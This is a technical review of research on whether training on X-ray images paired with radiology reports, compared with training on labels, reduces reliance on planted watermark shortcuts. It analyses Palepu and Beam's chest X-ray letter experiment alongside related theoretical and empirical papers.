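Palepu and Beam call this training self-supervised because nobody has to label the images for the task. The training signal is the pairing of each X-ray with its report, which the hospital already has on record. But radiologists wrote the reports and named diseases in them, and labelling programs like the one at Mount Sinai extract their labels from the same kind of text. The reports are therefore a detailed form of supervision, and Palepu and Beam also use the term "natural language supervision". Their image encoder also started from weights learned on ImageNet, which has human labels.

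### Classifying without a trained head

A trained pair of encoders can classify images without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and the text encoder turns it into a vector. The model assigns an image to the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. Users often average the vectors of several phrasings so that the result depends less on any one wording.

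Palepu and Beam built their descriptions from real reports. For each of five findings, they averaged the vectors of 50 reports on patients who had only that finding, then ranked the test X-rays by their similarity to the average. They needed labels to choose the 50 reports but did not train on those labels.

In zero-shot classification, the text vector replaces the weights *w* in a classifier's head. The model relies on a watermark if adding the watermark moves the image's vector towards or away from the text vector for a finding.

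### The argument from missing text

Palepu and Beam thought that a model trained in this way might ignore image features "that lacked a corresponding text anchor". Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The loss rewards an image feature only if it helps match the image with its text.
2. A radiology report does not mention the watermark on the X-ray.
3. So the watermark does not help with matching, and the encoder does not learn it.

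The conclusion doesn't follow, because a feature can help with matching without appearing in the text. Suppose half the reports in a batch of 32 mention fluid around the lung, and a watermark appears on all of those patients' X-rays and no others. An encoder that detected only the watermark would still narrow the candidates from 32 reports to 16, and the loss would fall from 3.47 to 2.77. The encoder would learn to place watermarked X-rays near reports that mention fluid. If someone then used such reports for zero-shot classification, the watermark would raise the score for fluid. The argument works only for a watermark unrelated to anything in the reports, which wouldn't be a shortcut.

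The premises have problems too. Palepu and Beam's loss also trains the model to match two cropped copies of the same X-ray, and a watermark that remains in both helps it do so, whatever the report contains. Reports can also mention shortcuts. For example, at a hospital that stamps "portable" on some X-rays, the radiologist may begin the report with the same word.

Cai and colleagues describe conditions under which the conclusion does hold. They prove that encoders which minimise a simplified version of the loss depend only on the features that the texts describe consistently, and not on features missing from the texts, even if the two are correlated. The proof assumes unlimited data, very flexible encoders and images that exactly determine their features. The last assumption makes the correlation harmless, because if an encoder can read the disease perfectly from the lungs, the watermark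 adds no information about the report. But X-rays are often ambiguous, and then the watermark provides information about the report that the lungs do not. Even when the lungs are clear enough, the watermark may be easier to learn, and real training stops long before it reaches a perfect minimum. Cai and colleagues also note that their simplified loss and the usual one need not have the same minimum.

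Their simulations show that it can be hard to tell whether an encoder has dropped a feature. They generated data with ten features and trained encoders on texts that described only some of them. When the features were independent, a small network could recover the described features from the image vectors almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all. When the features were correlated, it could partly recover some of the omitted ones. In their theory, this happens because the described features predict the omitted ones, even though the encoder makes no separate use of them. So a probe that finds the watermark in a representation may only be detecting the disease correlated with it.

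### A shortcut's share of the loss

In their discussion, Palepu and Beam offer another explanation that applies even if the watermark is useful. They suggest that matching an image to "a more nuanced text embedding" weakens the associations that produce shortcuts. A report contains more information than a label, so the watermark can account for a smaller part of what the model has to learn.

An idealised calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose half the patients have a finding, and a watermark agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. A model that predicts the label starts with a cross-entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms). Using the watermark alone, it can reduce this to −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, a drop of 0.368 nats, or 53 percent.

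A contrastive model trained with batches of 32 starts with a loss of ln 32 = 3.466 nats. By a standard result in information theory, its average loss on fresh batches can't fall below that value minus the information the image vectors carry about the texts. The watermark carries 0.368 nats of information about the finding, and if it is related to the report only through the finding, it can't carry more than that about the report. So until the encoder learns something besides the watermark, the loss can't fall below 3.098 nats, a reduction of at most 11 percent.

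The result depends on how much information the reports contain and how many shortcuts there are. The table gives upper limits, in nats, for four cases.

| Training task | Loss at chance | Most that training can remove | Most that watermarks can remove | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict one label | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 53% |
| Match detailed reports, one watermark | 3.466 | 3.466 | 0.368 | 11% |
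| Match reports that state only the finding, one watermark | 3.466 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 53% |
| Match detailed reports, five watermarks | 3.466 | 3.466 | 1.840 | 53% |

In the third case, every report on a patient with the finding is identical, so no encoder can tell which report belongs to which X-ray. Training can't remove most of the loss, and the watermark's share of the rest is the same as in supervised training. The last case assumes five independent findings, each present in half the patients and each with its own watermark. Palepu and Beam also used five watermarks and batches of 32, but real findings are neither independent nor so evenly split. The figures therefore don't describe their experiment, but they show that the watermark's share isn't guaranteed to be small there. Larger batches would help if the reports were detailed enough to tell more patients apart.

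The share of the loss also does not measure reliance. In both kinds of training, once the watermark is known, the lungs can add at most 0.325 nats of information about whether the finding is present. The additional pressure in contrastive training comes from the rest of the report. Some of the report's details will improve the encoder's reading of the disease, since matching "a small amount of fluid on the left" requires finding the fluid. Learning to match other details, such as the position of a pacemaker, may not help the encoder recognize the disease at all.

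### The case for robustness

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of training in a model simple enough to solve. Their encoders are linear, and their loss replaces the logarithms with differences in similarity. After training, the similarity between an image and a text is approximately a weighted sum over pairs of features, one from the image and one from the text. Each pair's weight is the average product of its two features in the training data.

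In their main example, the core feature is the cow and the shortcut is the grass. The core feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 to reflect that cows vary in appearance. The shortcut varies much less and stays close to 1 or −1. Its sign matches the label in nearly all training images but in only half of the test images.

In this model, the description of a class mentions the cow but not the grass. The weight on the cow is the average square of the core feature, 1² + 1² = 2. The weight on the grass is the average product of grass in the image and cow in the text, which is close to 1. For an image of the first class with a misleading background, the score averages 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, with a standard deviation of 2. The score is positive, which makes the classification correct, 69 percent of the time. With the right background, the score averages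 3 and the model is correct 93 percent of the time. Overall accuracy is 81 percent, and no model could exceed 85 percent on this data.

Supervised training classifies at most two-thirds of the test images correctly, and at most one-third of those with a misleading background. Xue and colleagues take this result from earlier work. It applies when the inputs have at least roughly as many dimensions as there are training images, which makes the counterexamples easy to memorise.

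Xue and colleagues attribute the advantage of contrastive training to comparisons within a class. A supervised model only has to separate cows from other animals, and it can do this well using the grass in the background. A contrastive model also has to match each cow image with its own caption rather than the captions of other cows, so it benefits from learning features that vary from one cow to the next.

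Their formula also confirms that the argument from missing text is flawed. The weight on the grass comes from pairing grass in the image with "cow" in the caption, so deleting every mention of grass from the captions would not change any predictions. Whether the captions describe the cow's appearance matters much more. If they only name the animal, the weight on the cow falls from 2 to 1, and accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds falls to 50 percent.

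The other mechanism they propose involves several classes. Most pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves, but bare trees appear behind wolves and ski slopes. The label "wolf" teaches a supervised model little about the trees in the picture, whereas a caption that mentions the bare tree can teach a contrastive model that trees need not be green. In one of their examples, the shortcut is ten times as strong as the core feature, and features appear at a third of their usual strength in pictures of other classes. Supervised accuracy is then at most 60 percent, while contrastive accuracy can reach 100 percent. But with these values, their condition for 100 percent is met only with more than 3,584 classes. With fewer, their theorem on captions limits accuracy to 50 percent, even if the captions mention everything in the picture.

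The team tested the theory on handwritten digits, with the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. In training, 99.5 percent of images in one class had a blue background, and 99.5 percent in the other had a red one. On test images with random backgrounds, contrastive training did better than supervised training when the captions identified the exact digit. Captions that named the exact shade of the background made almost no difference.

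The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, using two collections of captioned photographs, and tested them on six altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. The contrastive models had higher effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted data beyond what their accuracy on ordinary data would predict. But their ordinary accuracy was lower, so they were about as accurate on the shifted data as the models they were compared with. Replacing the captions with bare labels reduced the advantage. Removing comparisons within a class also reduced it in a separate experiment with encoders trained from scratch.

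This theory covers only zero-shot classification. Xue and colleagues warn that training a new classifier on the image vectors is supervised learning and has the same weakness. Palepu and Beam did such training before their main comparison, so the theory alone can't explain their result.

### The case against

In Xue and colleagues' main example, the shortcut and the core feature have the same average strength. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, used nearly the same model but made the shortcut stronger, as when the background fills most of the picture. Let the core feature have mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and let the shortcut have mean μ and standard deviation *r*. The shortcut agrees with the label in a share *p* of the training pairs. Wang and colleagues prove that if μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2 and *p* is close to 1, the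 zero-shot error on images with a misleading shortcut is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where

κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μ*p*) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μ*p* − 1)²*r*²)

and Φ(κ) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below κ.

With σ = 1, μ = 2, *r* = 0.5 and *p* close to 1, κ = (1 + 2 − 4)/√(4 + 9 × 0.25) = −1/2.5 = −0.4. The model therefore gets at least 66 percent of the misleading images wrong, which is worse than guessing. When the shortcut points to the right class, the same theorem gives an accuracy of at least 98 percent. Xue and colleagues' formula predicts an error of about 81 percent on the misleading images, because the two features then have equal weights and the shortcut is twice as strong.

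The two theorems are therefore compatible. Zero-shot accuracy on misleading images is 69 percent when the shortcut is as strong as the core feature, and at most 34 percent when the shortcut is twice as strong. Wang and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss offers no additional robustness. Their theorem proves that contrastive training can fail badly, but it gives no figure for supervised training, so it does not prove that contrastive training is no better.

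They made the comparison on a dataset they call ColoredCOCO, which has nine classes of object on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80 percent of the images in each class had that class's own colour, and the rest had other colours. In the test data, the classes appeared with one another's colours. They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models with the contrastive loss, using captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the background colour, and compared them with the same image encoders fine-tuned on labels. Neither kind of caption made the models noticeably more robust than fine-tuning on labels did. The result was similar when they replaced the text encoder with an idealised one, so poor understanding of the captions was not the cause.

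ColoredCOCO is a fair test of the contrastive loss but not of detailed captions. Every caption followed a template, such as "a photo of" followed by the object's name, so captions for a class differed at most in the colour they mentioned. Xue and colleagues' theory predicts little or no benefit from such captions. Wang and colleagues also applied the contrastive loss only during fine-tuning, to models that had already learned from web data. They built a separate benchmark of animal photographs, CounterAnimal, to test pretrained models without fine-tuning.

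In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger negative result. In their model, each caption names either the label or the shortcut, for example "waterbird" or "water background". When birds and backgrounds nearly always go together, both captions fit almost the same images, so the text encoder gives them the same vector. If the core feature is also noisy, the image encoder gives more weight to the shortcut. Zero-shot classification of the bird is then worse than random on the worst group, even with unlimited training data, while classification of the background is nearly perfect.

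In Setlur and colleagues' model, variation in the core feature increases reliance on the shortcut, whereas in Xue and colleagues' model it makes contrastive training robust. The models use different losses, but the captions explain much of the disagreement. Xue and colleagues' captions describe how each cow looks, so variation among cows helps the model match images to captions. Setlur and colleagues' captions give only the bird's name, so variation among birds is noise. On this reading, contrastive training should help most when the text describes how the core feature differs between images, as a radiology report does when it gives the size and side of a fluid collection rather than only noting "no change".

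### Shortcuts in both the image and the text

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested a shortcut designed to make matching as easy as possible. They used two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, and gave each image its own number. They printed the number across the top of the image in handwritten digits and added it to the end of each of its captions. The images and captions were otherwise unchanged, so a model could still learn everything it would have learned without the numbers.

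They fine-tuned CLIP on these data and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. They measured how often each model found the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption, among its top one, five or ten choices. These six percentages sum to at most 600. Both models scored perfectly when the test data had numbers. The table gives the scores on test data without numbers. Its last two columns are for remedies that the team added to the training with numbers. The ranges come from separate sets of runs.

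| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With caption reconstruction | With feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 544 | 436–437 | 464 | 495 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447–448 | 149–159 | 223 | 236 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409 | 3 | 275 | 3 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363–364 | 1 | 71 | 1 |

VSE++ learned to match the numbers and almost nothing else. CLIP had already learned to match images and captions, but fine-tuning on the numbers made it worse at this. So pretraining on images and text did not stop a new shortcut from displacing features the model already had.

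In a control experiment, Bleeker and colleagues added the numbers to only the images or only the captions. CLIP's scores did not fall, and those of VSE++ fell only slightly. This is the result we would expect from the argument about missing text when a mark appears in the image but not in the text. However, the numbers were unrelated to the content of the photographs, so the control doesn't cover a hospital watermark, which is correlated with findings that the accompanying medical report does mention.

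The team also varied how precisely the numbers identified a pair by drawing them at random from ranges of different sizes. With a larger range, fewer pairs in a batch shared a number, and the models did worse when tested without the numbers. The calculation of a shortcut's share of the loss predicts this pattern. Each binary digit of the number shared by an image and its caption can reduce the loss by up to 0.693 nats, and a number unique to each pair can remove the whole loss, leaving no error for the model to learn anything else from. A watermark only weakly associated with one finding would remove little of the loss.

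Researchers call this loss of available information feature suppression. According to Bleeker and colleagues, Robinson and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network can reach a low contrastive loss in several ways, some of which leave out useful features of the input. Robinson and colleagues proposed a remedy called implicit feature modification, which alters the features the encoder is using to tell pairs apart, so that it has to find others. The other remedy in the table requires the text encoder's vector to contain enough information to reconstruct a separate language model's representation of the caption's meaning, which stops the text encoder from keeping only the number.

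Both remedies helped CLIP, but neither restored the scores it reached when trained without numbers. Only caption reconstruction helped VSE++, which, unlike CLIP, had no earlier training.

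## The watermark experiment on chest X-rays

In a four-page paper presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2022, Palepu and Beam printed letters on chest X-rays. The letters appeared only on the images but tended to accompany diseases that the reports described. This was a harder case than the one Bleeker and colleagues tested, in which the numbers printed on photographs had nothing to do with what the photographs showed.

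### The letters on the images

The training images came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with their radiology reports. Palepu and Beam give its size as 227,835 X-rays, but this is probably the number of examinations. In *TIER* (2022), a later paper on a different training method, they count 377,095 images from 65,379 patients and note that one examination often includes both a front and a side view.

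The images for fine-tuning and testing came from CheXpert, another public collection, with 224,316 X-rays. Palepu and Beam fine-tuned their networks on a random 1 percent of its training images. According to the slides for their workshop talk, this was 2,235 X-rays, and they used another 447 to monitor progress. They tested the networks on 234 CheXpert images that three radiologists had labelled by consensus.

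The networks had to detect five findings, each with its own letter: atelectasis (A), the collapse of part of a lung; cardiomegaly (C), an enlarged heart; consolidation (N), in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces; edema (E), fluid in the lung tissue; and pleural effusion (P), fluid around the lung.

A random draw decided which letters each training image received. One image in ten received none. Of the rest, 90 percent received correct letters (one for every finding the patient had), and 10 percent received incorrect letters (one for every finding the patient did not have). The table shows the possible outcomes for three patients.

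| Patient's findings | No letters drawn (10%) | Correct letters (81%) | Incorrect letters (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | A, C, N, E, P |
| Effusion | none | P | A, C, N, E |
| Effusion and edema | none | E, P | A, C, N |

A patient with effusion therefore has a P on the image with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a patient without effusion has one with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If a quarter of patients have effusion, 75 percent of the images with a P show effusion, compared with 6.5 percent of the images without a P. Ranking patients by the letter alone gives an AUC of 0.86. The supervised network that Palepu and Beam trained on clean X-rays had an AUC of 0.866 on the test images, so the letter was about as good a predictor as the patient's anatomy, and presumably much easier to extract.

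The letters are more informative in combination, because incorrect sets often show an unlikely combination of findings. Few patients have all five findings, so an image with all five letters probably belongs to a healthy patient. An image with only a P belongs either to a patient with only effusion or, if the letters are incorrect, to a patient with all four other findings and no effusion. Suppose 5 percent of patients have only effusion and 0.5 percent have only the other four findings. Then the odds that a lone P is correct are 0.81 × 5 to 0.09 × 0.5, or 90 to 1. So the training data contained few images in which a lone letter indicated the wrong label, and a network could learn to rely on lone letters almost completely.

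The test images carried at most one letter. For each finding, Palepu and Beam put the letter on the X-rays of all patients with the finding in the aligned set, and of all patients without the finding in the reversed set. They also tested the networks on the original images.

### Two ways to train the same network

Both kinds of training started with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. For supervised training, Palepu and Beam gave the network five outputs, one for each finding, and added up the cross-entropy losses. For image-text training, they trained it to output a vector of 128 numbers that matched a vector of the same length for the report. The report text was usually the two sections in which radiologists describe and summarise what they see. If both were missing, Palepu and Beam used the section on comparisons with earlier images or, failing that, the first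 100 words of the report. Training ran for 50 passes through the data. They trained each kind of network once on clean X-rays and once on X-rays with letters, which gave four networks.

The text encoder was Microsoft's *CXR-BERT-specialized*, a language model for radiology reports. Palepu and Beam froze it and trained only a final layer on top. *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* (Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues, 2022) describes how Microsoft had trained the model. It first learned to fill in missing words in medical abstracts, hospital notes and MIMIC-CXR reports, and then to match the summary of a report to the detailed description in the same report. In the last stage, Microsoft trained it contrastively together with a ResNet-50 on images from MIMIC-CXR.

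That last stage complicates the comparison. The text encoder had already learned from clean X-rays in the same collection which differences between reports correspond to visible differences between images. Palepu and Beam then trained their image encoder to match the text encoder's vectors, but trained their supervised network without them. Any advantage of the image-text network may therefore come partly from the earlier training on clean pairs, and not only from using reports instead of labels.

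Finally, Palepu and Beam fine-tuned all four networks on the clean CheXpert images for 100 passes at a tenth of the original learning rate. Until then, the image-text networks had no classification heads and classified images by zero-shot comparison with report vectors. Palepu and Beam gave them new heads and kept the supervised networks' existing ones, so all four had the same architecture.

### The scores

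The table gives the AUCs averaged over the five findings.

| Network | Stage | Original images | Aligned letters | Reversed letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, trained on clean X-rays | Before fine-tuning | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| | After | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Image-text, trained on clean X-rays | Before | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| | After | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| Supervised, trained with letters | Before | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
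| | After | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Image-text, trained with letters | Before | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| | After | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The letters hardly affected the networks trained on clean X-rays, so they didn't cover up anything important or confuse a network that had never learned to use them. The large changes in the lower half of the table therefore come from what the other networks learned from the letters.

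After fine-tuning, the supervised network trained with letters ranked only 12 in every thousand pairs of reversed images correctly, up from 1. All of this gain came from edema, where its AUC rose from 0.000 to 0.060. For the other four findings, the letter still decided nearly every comparison. Fine-tuning made this network worse on the original images, mainly because its AUC for atelectasis fell from 0.867 to 0.638. The same fine-tuning did not cause this loss in the supervised network trained on clean X-rays, and Palepu and Beam do not explain the difference.

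The image-text network trained with letters scored 0.165 on reversed images before fine-tuning, so it ranked about five out of six pairs in the wrong order. It scored 0.686 on images without letters, so it had learned to recognise disease to some extent, but a letter usually outweighed whatever it detected in the rest of the image. After fine-tuning it scored 0.648 on reversed images, which is better than chance, but its advantage over chance was still only about half of what it was on the original images. The effect varied between findings. For effusion, it scored 0.974 with aligned letters and 0.595 with reversed ones, while for atelectasis it scored 0.726 and 0.567.

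AUCs near 0 and 1 are hard to compare with those in the middle of the range, because even a large change in the scores behind them may barely move the AUC. A rough conversion helps. Suppose the scores of patients with and without a finding follow two bell curves of equal width, and let *d* be the distance between their averages in standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. On the original images, *d* measures the effect of the disease. If a letter raises a patient's score by *s* standard deviations, it adds *s* to *d* in the aligned set and subtracts *s* in the reversed set, so *s* is half the difference between the two. For the fine-tuned image-text network, *d* is 1.79 in the aligned set and 0.54 in the reversed set, so *s* is 0.63. The next table does the same for both networks trained with letters.

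| Network trained with letters | Effect of disease | Effect of letter | Letter divided by disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, before fine-tuning | 1.6 | at least 4.4 | at least 2.7 |
| Supervised, after | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Image-text, before | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Image-text, after | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

These figures are approximate, since they come from averages over five findings and real scores need not follow bell curves, but they change how the results before fine-tuning look. Palepu and Beam describe the image-text network at that stage as more robust than the supervised one, and a letter did move its scores less. But it was also much worse at detecting disease, and the letter still outweighed the disease by a factor of almost three, about the same as in the fine-tuned supervised network. The image-text network gave more weight to the disease than to the letter only after fine-tuning.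 So the evidence that training on reports reduces reliance on shortcuts depends mostly on the comparison after fine-tuning, which also involves a new head.

Palepu and Beam also claim that image-text networks "forget" shortcuts more quickly, but whether they do depends on what counts as forgetting. Their evidence is the change from 0.165 to 0.648 and a set of curves in the slides that track each network's loss on clean X-rays during fine-tuning. The supervised network trained with letters, which they call "stubborn" on their conference poster, did not reach a loss comparable to the others' in the same number of passes.

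### The attribution maps

To see which parts of an X-ray the networks used, Palepu and Beam made maps with a method called integrated gradients. It fades the image in from black and measures, at each step, how much the network's score would change if a given pixel were slightly brighter. For a pixel with value *x*ᵢ and a score *F*, the pixel's contribution is

*x*ᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(α*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0, the black image, to 1, the full X-ray. The contributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the score for the X-ray and the score for the black image. Because such maps tend to be noisy, Palepu and Beam averaged them over several copies of each image with random noise added.

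They then measured the cosine similarity between pairs of maps for every test image. One comparison was between the same network's maps for an X-ray with and without letters. The other was between two networks' maps for the same X-ray, where one network had been trained with letters and the other without. The supervised networks' maps differed considerably in both comparisons. In the printed example, an X-ray assessed for atelectasis, the supervised network trained with letters seemed to use only the letters when they were present. The image-text networks' maps were much more alike in both comparisons, and Palepu and Beam concluded that the two image-text networks were "functionally similar" even though one had been trained on X-rays with letters.

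The scores contradict this conclusion. Palepu and Beam made the maps before fine-tuning, when the image-text network trained with letters scored 0.165 on reversed images and the one trained on clean X-rays scored 0.737. Two networks that rank the same patients so differently are not functionally similar, at least when letters are present. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the maps, because integrated gradients guarantee only that networks computing the same function have the same maps. Networks with similar maps may still compute different functions.

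A network can rely heavily on a letter even when its maps look similar, because small differences in score can decide a ranking. Suppose every patient's X-ray has a similarity between 0.30 and 0.34 to the report vector for atelectasis, and adding the letter A raises it by 0.05. Any patient with the letter will then outrank any patient without it. Most of the similarity still comes from the rest of the image, so a map of pixel contributions may change little when the letter appears. The supervised network's scores of 1.000 and 0.001 had already established that letters dominated its predictions, and its maps support that finding. The image-text maps show that the letter was not the only thing affecting the score, but its effect could still have been large. None of the maps apply to the fine-tuned networks, where the image-text network had its clearest advantage.

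### Alternative explanations

Palepu and Beam changed several things at once when they replaced labels with reports. Part of their image-text loss matches two altered copies of each X-ray, which requires no text. They did not include a third network trained only on this image-to-image task, with the same letters and fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the reports were responsible for the result. If such a network had also scored about 0.65 on reversed images, the text would have contributed little. They also did not test a text encoder without Microsoft's earlier training on clean X-rays, so the contribution of that training is unknown too.

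Image-text training also led to worse average performance when the networks were trained on clean X-rays, which had no letters to learn. Palepu and Beam write that the fine-tuned image-text network performed "comparably to or slightly better than" the supervised one in this case, but their appendix gives average AUCs of 0.812 for the image-text network and 0.867 for the supervised one. The image-text network was better on cardiomegaly (0.850 against 0.841) and consolidation (0.899 against 0.892), but worse on the other three findings. The largest gap was for atelectasis, where it scored 0.642 and the supervised network scored 0.844. Without atelectasis, the averages would be 0.855 and 0.873.

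This weakness matters for the main claim, because a network that has learned less of everything may also have learned less about the letters. The image-text method can do much better than it did here. For *TIER*, Palepu and Beam trained another image-text network on clean MIMIC-CXR images, starting with image and text encoders that Boecking and colleagues had trained together. Without any added penalty, it reached an average zero-shot AUC of 0.897 for the same five findings, compared with 0.889 for a supervised network. The 0.897 is much higher than the 0.749 in the earlier experiment, though the test images were different. The earlier experiment doesn't show whether a stronger image-text network would depend less on the letters because it reads the lungs better, or would learn the letters more thoroughly too.

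Palepu and Beam report one training run for each network and no margins of error. With only 234 test images, the scores are fairly uncertain. If 50 of the images showed a finding, a standard formula would give an AUC of 0.648 for that finding a 95 percent margin of about 0.09 in either direction. Averaging over five findings reduces the uncertainty, but by less than if each finding were tested on different patients. The choice of test patients could explain small differences, such as 0.804 against 0.814 on the original images, but the difference between 0.648 and 0.012 is far too large for that. The margin also leaves out variation between training runs, which could matter a good deal for an intermediate result like 0.648. In *TIER*, Palepu and Beam used the 234 images for validation and tested on a separate CheXpert set of 668 images labelled by five radiologists.

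### Letters compared with real shortcuts

Palepu and Beam acknowledge that the link between their letters and the labels was probably stronger than in a typical dataset. They chose a strong link to make reliance on the letters easy to see, and they expect the result to hold for weaker links. The direction of the result may well hold, but a weaker link would give the supervised network more counterexamples to learn from, so the difference between the two kinds of training could be smaller.

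Palepu and Beam consider the letters fairly realistic in other respects, because earlier studies had found that networks use left-right markers and hospital tokens on X-rays. However, the reports never mention the letters, though they do mention tubes and catheters. Palepu and Beam's slides give catheter insertion, alongside an enlarged heart, as an example of a concept that an image-text network learns from reports. Boecking and colleagues warn that matching whole images to whole reports can lead a network to associate chest tubes with mentions of a collapsed lung. Reports therefore mention shortcuts of this kind, which Palepu and Beam hoped they would not. This makes the letters a favourable test of image-text training, yet the network still relied heavily on them before fine-tuning.

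Palepu and Beam don't present the method as a full solution. They note that the fine-tuned image-text network trained with letters was still "failing almost half of the time" on reversed images. That phrase loosely describes an AUC of 0.648, which means the network ranked about 35 percent of pairs wrongly. They also say more work is needed to establish whether the features it learned are clinically relevant.

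### Later work

Searches found no replication of the experiment by Palepu and Beam or any other group. Palepu's list of publications, which runs to 2023, includes no extension of it. His doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Foundation Models in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Palepu, 2025), devotes part of a chapter to whether training on text protects CLIP-style models from shortcuts. The abstract describes the protective effects as "potential" and reports no new figures for them.

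*TIER* addresses a related problem, the tendency of image-text networks to connect a word with too much of the image. The image encoder divides each X-ray into a grid of 49 patches, and Palepu and Beam compute how similar each word of the report is to each patch. They turn the similarities for a word into probabilities *p*ⱼ that add up to 1 and penalise their entropy, −Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ. The entropy is highest, ln 49 = 3.89, when a word is equally similar to every patch, and approaches 0 when the word matches only one. A second penalty does the same for each patch's similarities to the words. With both penalties, the average zero-shot AUC rose from 0.897 to 0.903.

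This method would not necessarily reduce reliance on printed letters. It discourages a network from using features spread over the whole image, such as the contrast of a particular scanner, but a letter in one corner fits in one or two patches. A network that associated the word "effusion" only with the patch containing a P would receive a low penalty.

*Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?* (2026) compares medical and general-purpose image-text models and finds the general-purpose ones particularly vulnerable to words printed over medical images. Palepu and Beam's result may therefore not hold for CLIP models trained on web images. Their image encoder started from ImageNet and had not learned from captioned web images, in which printed words often match the caption. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal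 and colleagues, 2026) examines a medical image-text model for shortcuts that occur naturally in hospital data, such as chest drains.

Neither study compares matched networks trained with labels and with reports on the same planted shortcut, so neither confirms or refutes the difference between 0.012 and 0.648. Palepu and Beam published their code, and other researchers can obtain both datasets, so they could repeat the experiment with several training runs and add the missing network trained on images alone.

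## What it means to forget a shortcut, and what makes forgetting fast or slow

Fine-tuning can stop a shortcut from causing errors in three ways, all of which researchers call forgetting. The encoder may stop encoding the shortcut, so its representation no longer reveals whether an X-ray had a watermark. The head may stop using the watermark even though the encoder still encodes it. Or the signs of disease may come to outweigh the watermark, which still affects the model's output as much as before. Palepu and Beam claimed that image-text networks forget shortcuts faster than supervised ones, but they didn't say which of these changes they meant, and their scores can't be used to distinguish them.

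### Testing for each kind of forgetting

A probe on the frozen representations tests whether the encoder still represents the watermark. The baseline is a probe on an encoder that has seen only clean X-rays, because that encoder may also respond to a bright letter in the corner. If the first probe does no better than the baseline, the original encoder has lost whatever it learned about the watermark.

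If adding the watermark to an image barely changes the score, the head no longer uses it, whatever the probe finds.

The AUC on a reversed test set rises above 0.5 once the disease has a larger effect than the watermark in most pairs of patients. This can happen while the watermark's effect stays the same.

These differences matter in a clinic. If the network still uses the watermark but gives more weight to signs of disease, it will still misjudge patients whose signs are faint. And if the encoder still encodes the watermark, later fine-tuning on watermarked images can make the network rely on it again.

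### Fine-tuning with and without watermarks

Suppose a classifier computes the score *w*ₛ*s* + *w*꜀*c* + *b*. The shortcut *s* is 1 if the X-ray has a watermark and 0 otherwise. The core feature *c* is a reading of the lungs that averages 1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a variance of 0.5 within each group, so the groups overlap a little. Half the patients are sick. After pretraining on watermarked images, the shortcut weight *w*ₛ is 4, the core weight *w*꜀ is 1 and the constant *b* is 0. During fine-tuning, each image changes each weight by learning rate × error × input, where the error is the label (1 for sick, 0 for healthy) minus the predicted probability of disease.

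If no fine-tuning image has a watermark, *s* is always 0, so the shortcut weight stays at 4 however long training lasts. The core weight grows towards 4, the value that gives correct probabilities on this data. The AUC on a reversed test set is Φ(2 − *w*ₛ/*w*꜀), so it rises as the core weight grows.

| Stage | Core weight | Shortcut weight | AUC, no watermarks | AUC, aligned | AUC, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
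| Before fine-tuning | 1 | 4 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.023 |
| Clean images, early | 2 | 4 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Clean images, later | 3 | 4 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.748 |
| Clean images, end | 4 | 4 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| Random watermarks, end | 4 | 0 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

Fine-tuning on clean images raises the reversed AUC from 0.023 to 0.841, but the classifier has not forgotten the watermark at all. Adding a watermark to an X-ray still raises the score by 4. The AUC stops at 0.841 because the lungs are sometimes ambiguous, which limits how large the core weight can usefully become.

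The last row shows the result of fine-tuning on images where half the sick and half the healthy patients have a watermark. A typical healthy patient with a watermark starts with a score of 4 − 1 = 3, or a 95 percent probability of disease, so the error is −0.95. A typical sick patient with a watermark starts with a score of 5, so the error is only 0.007. The healthy patients therefore lower the shortcut weight much more than the sick patients raise it, and the weight falls until the watermark has no effect.

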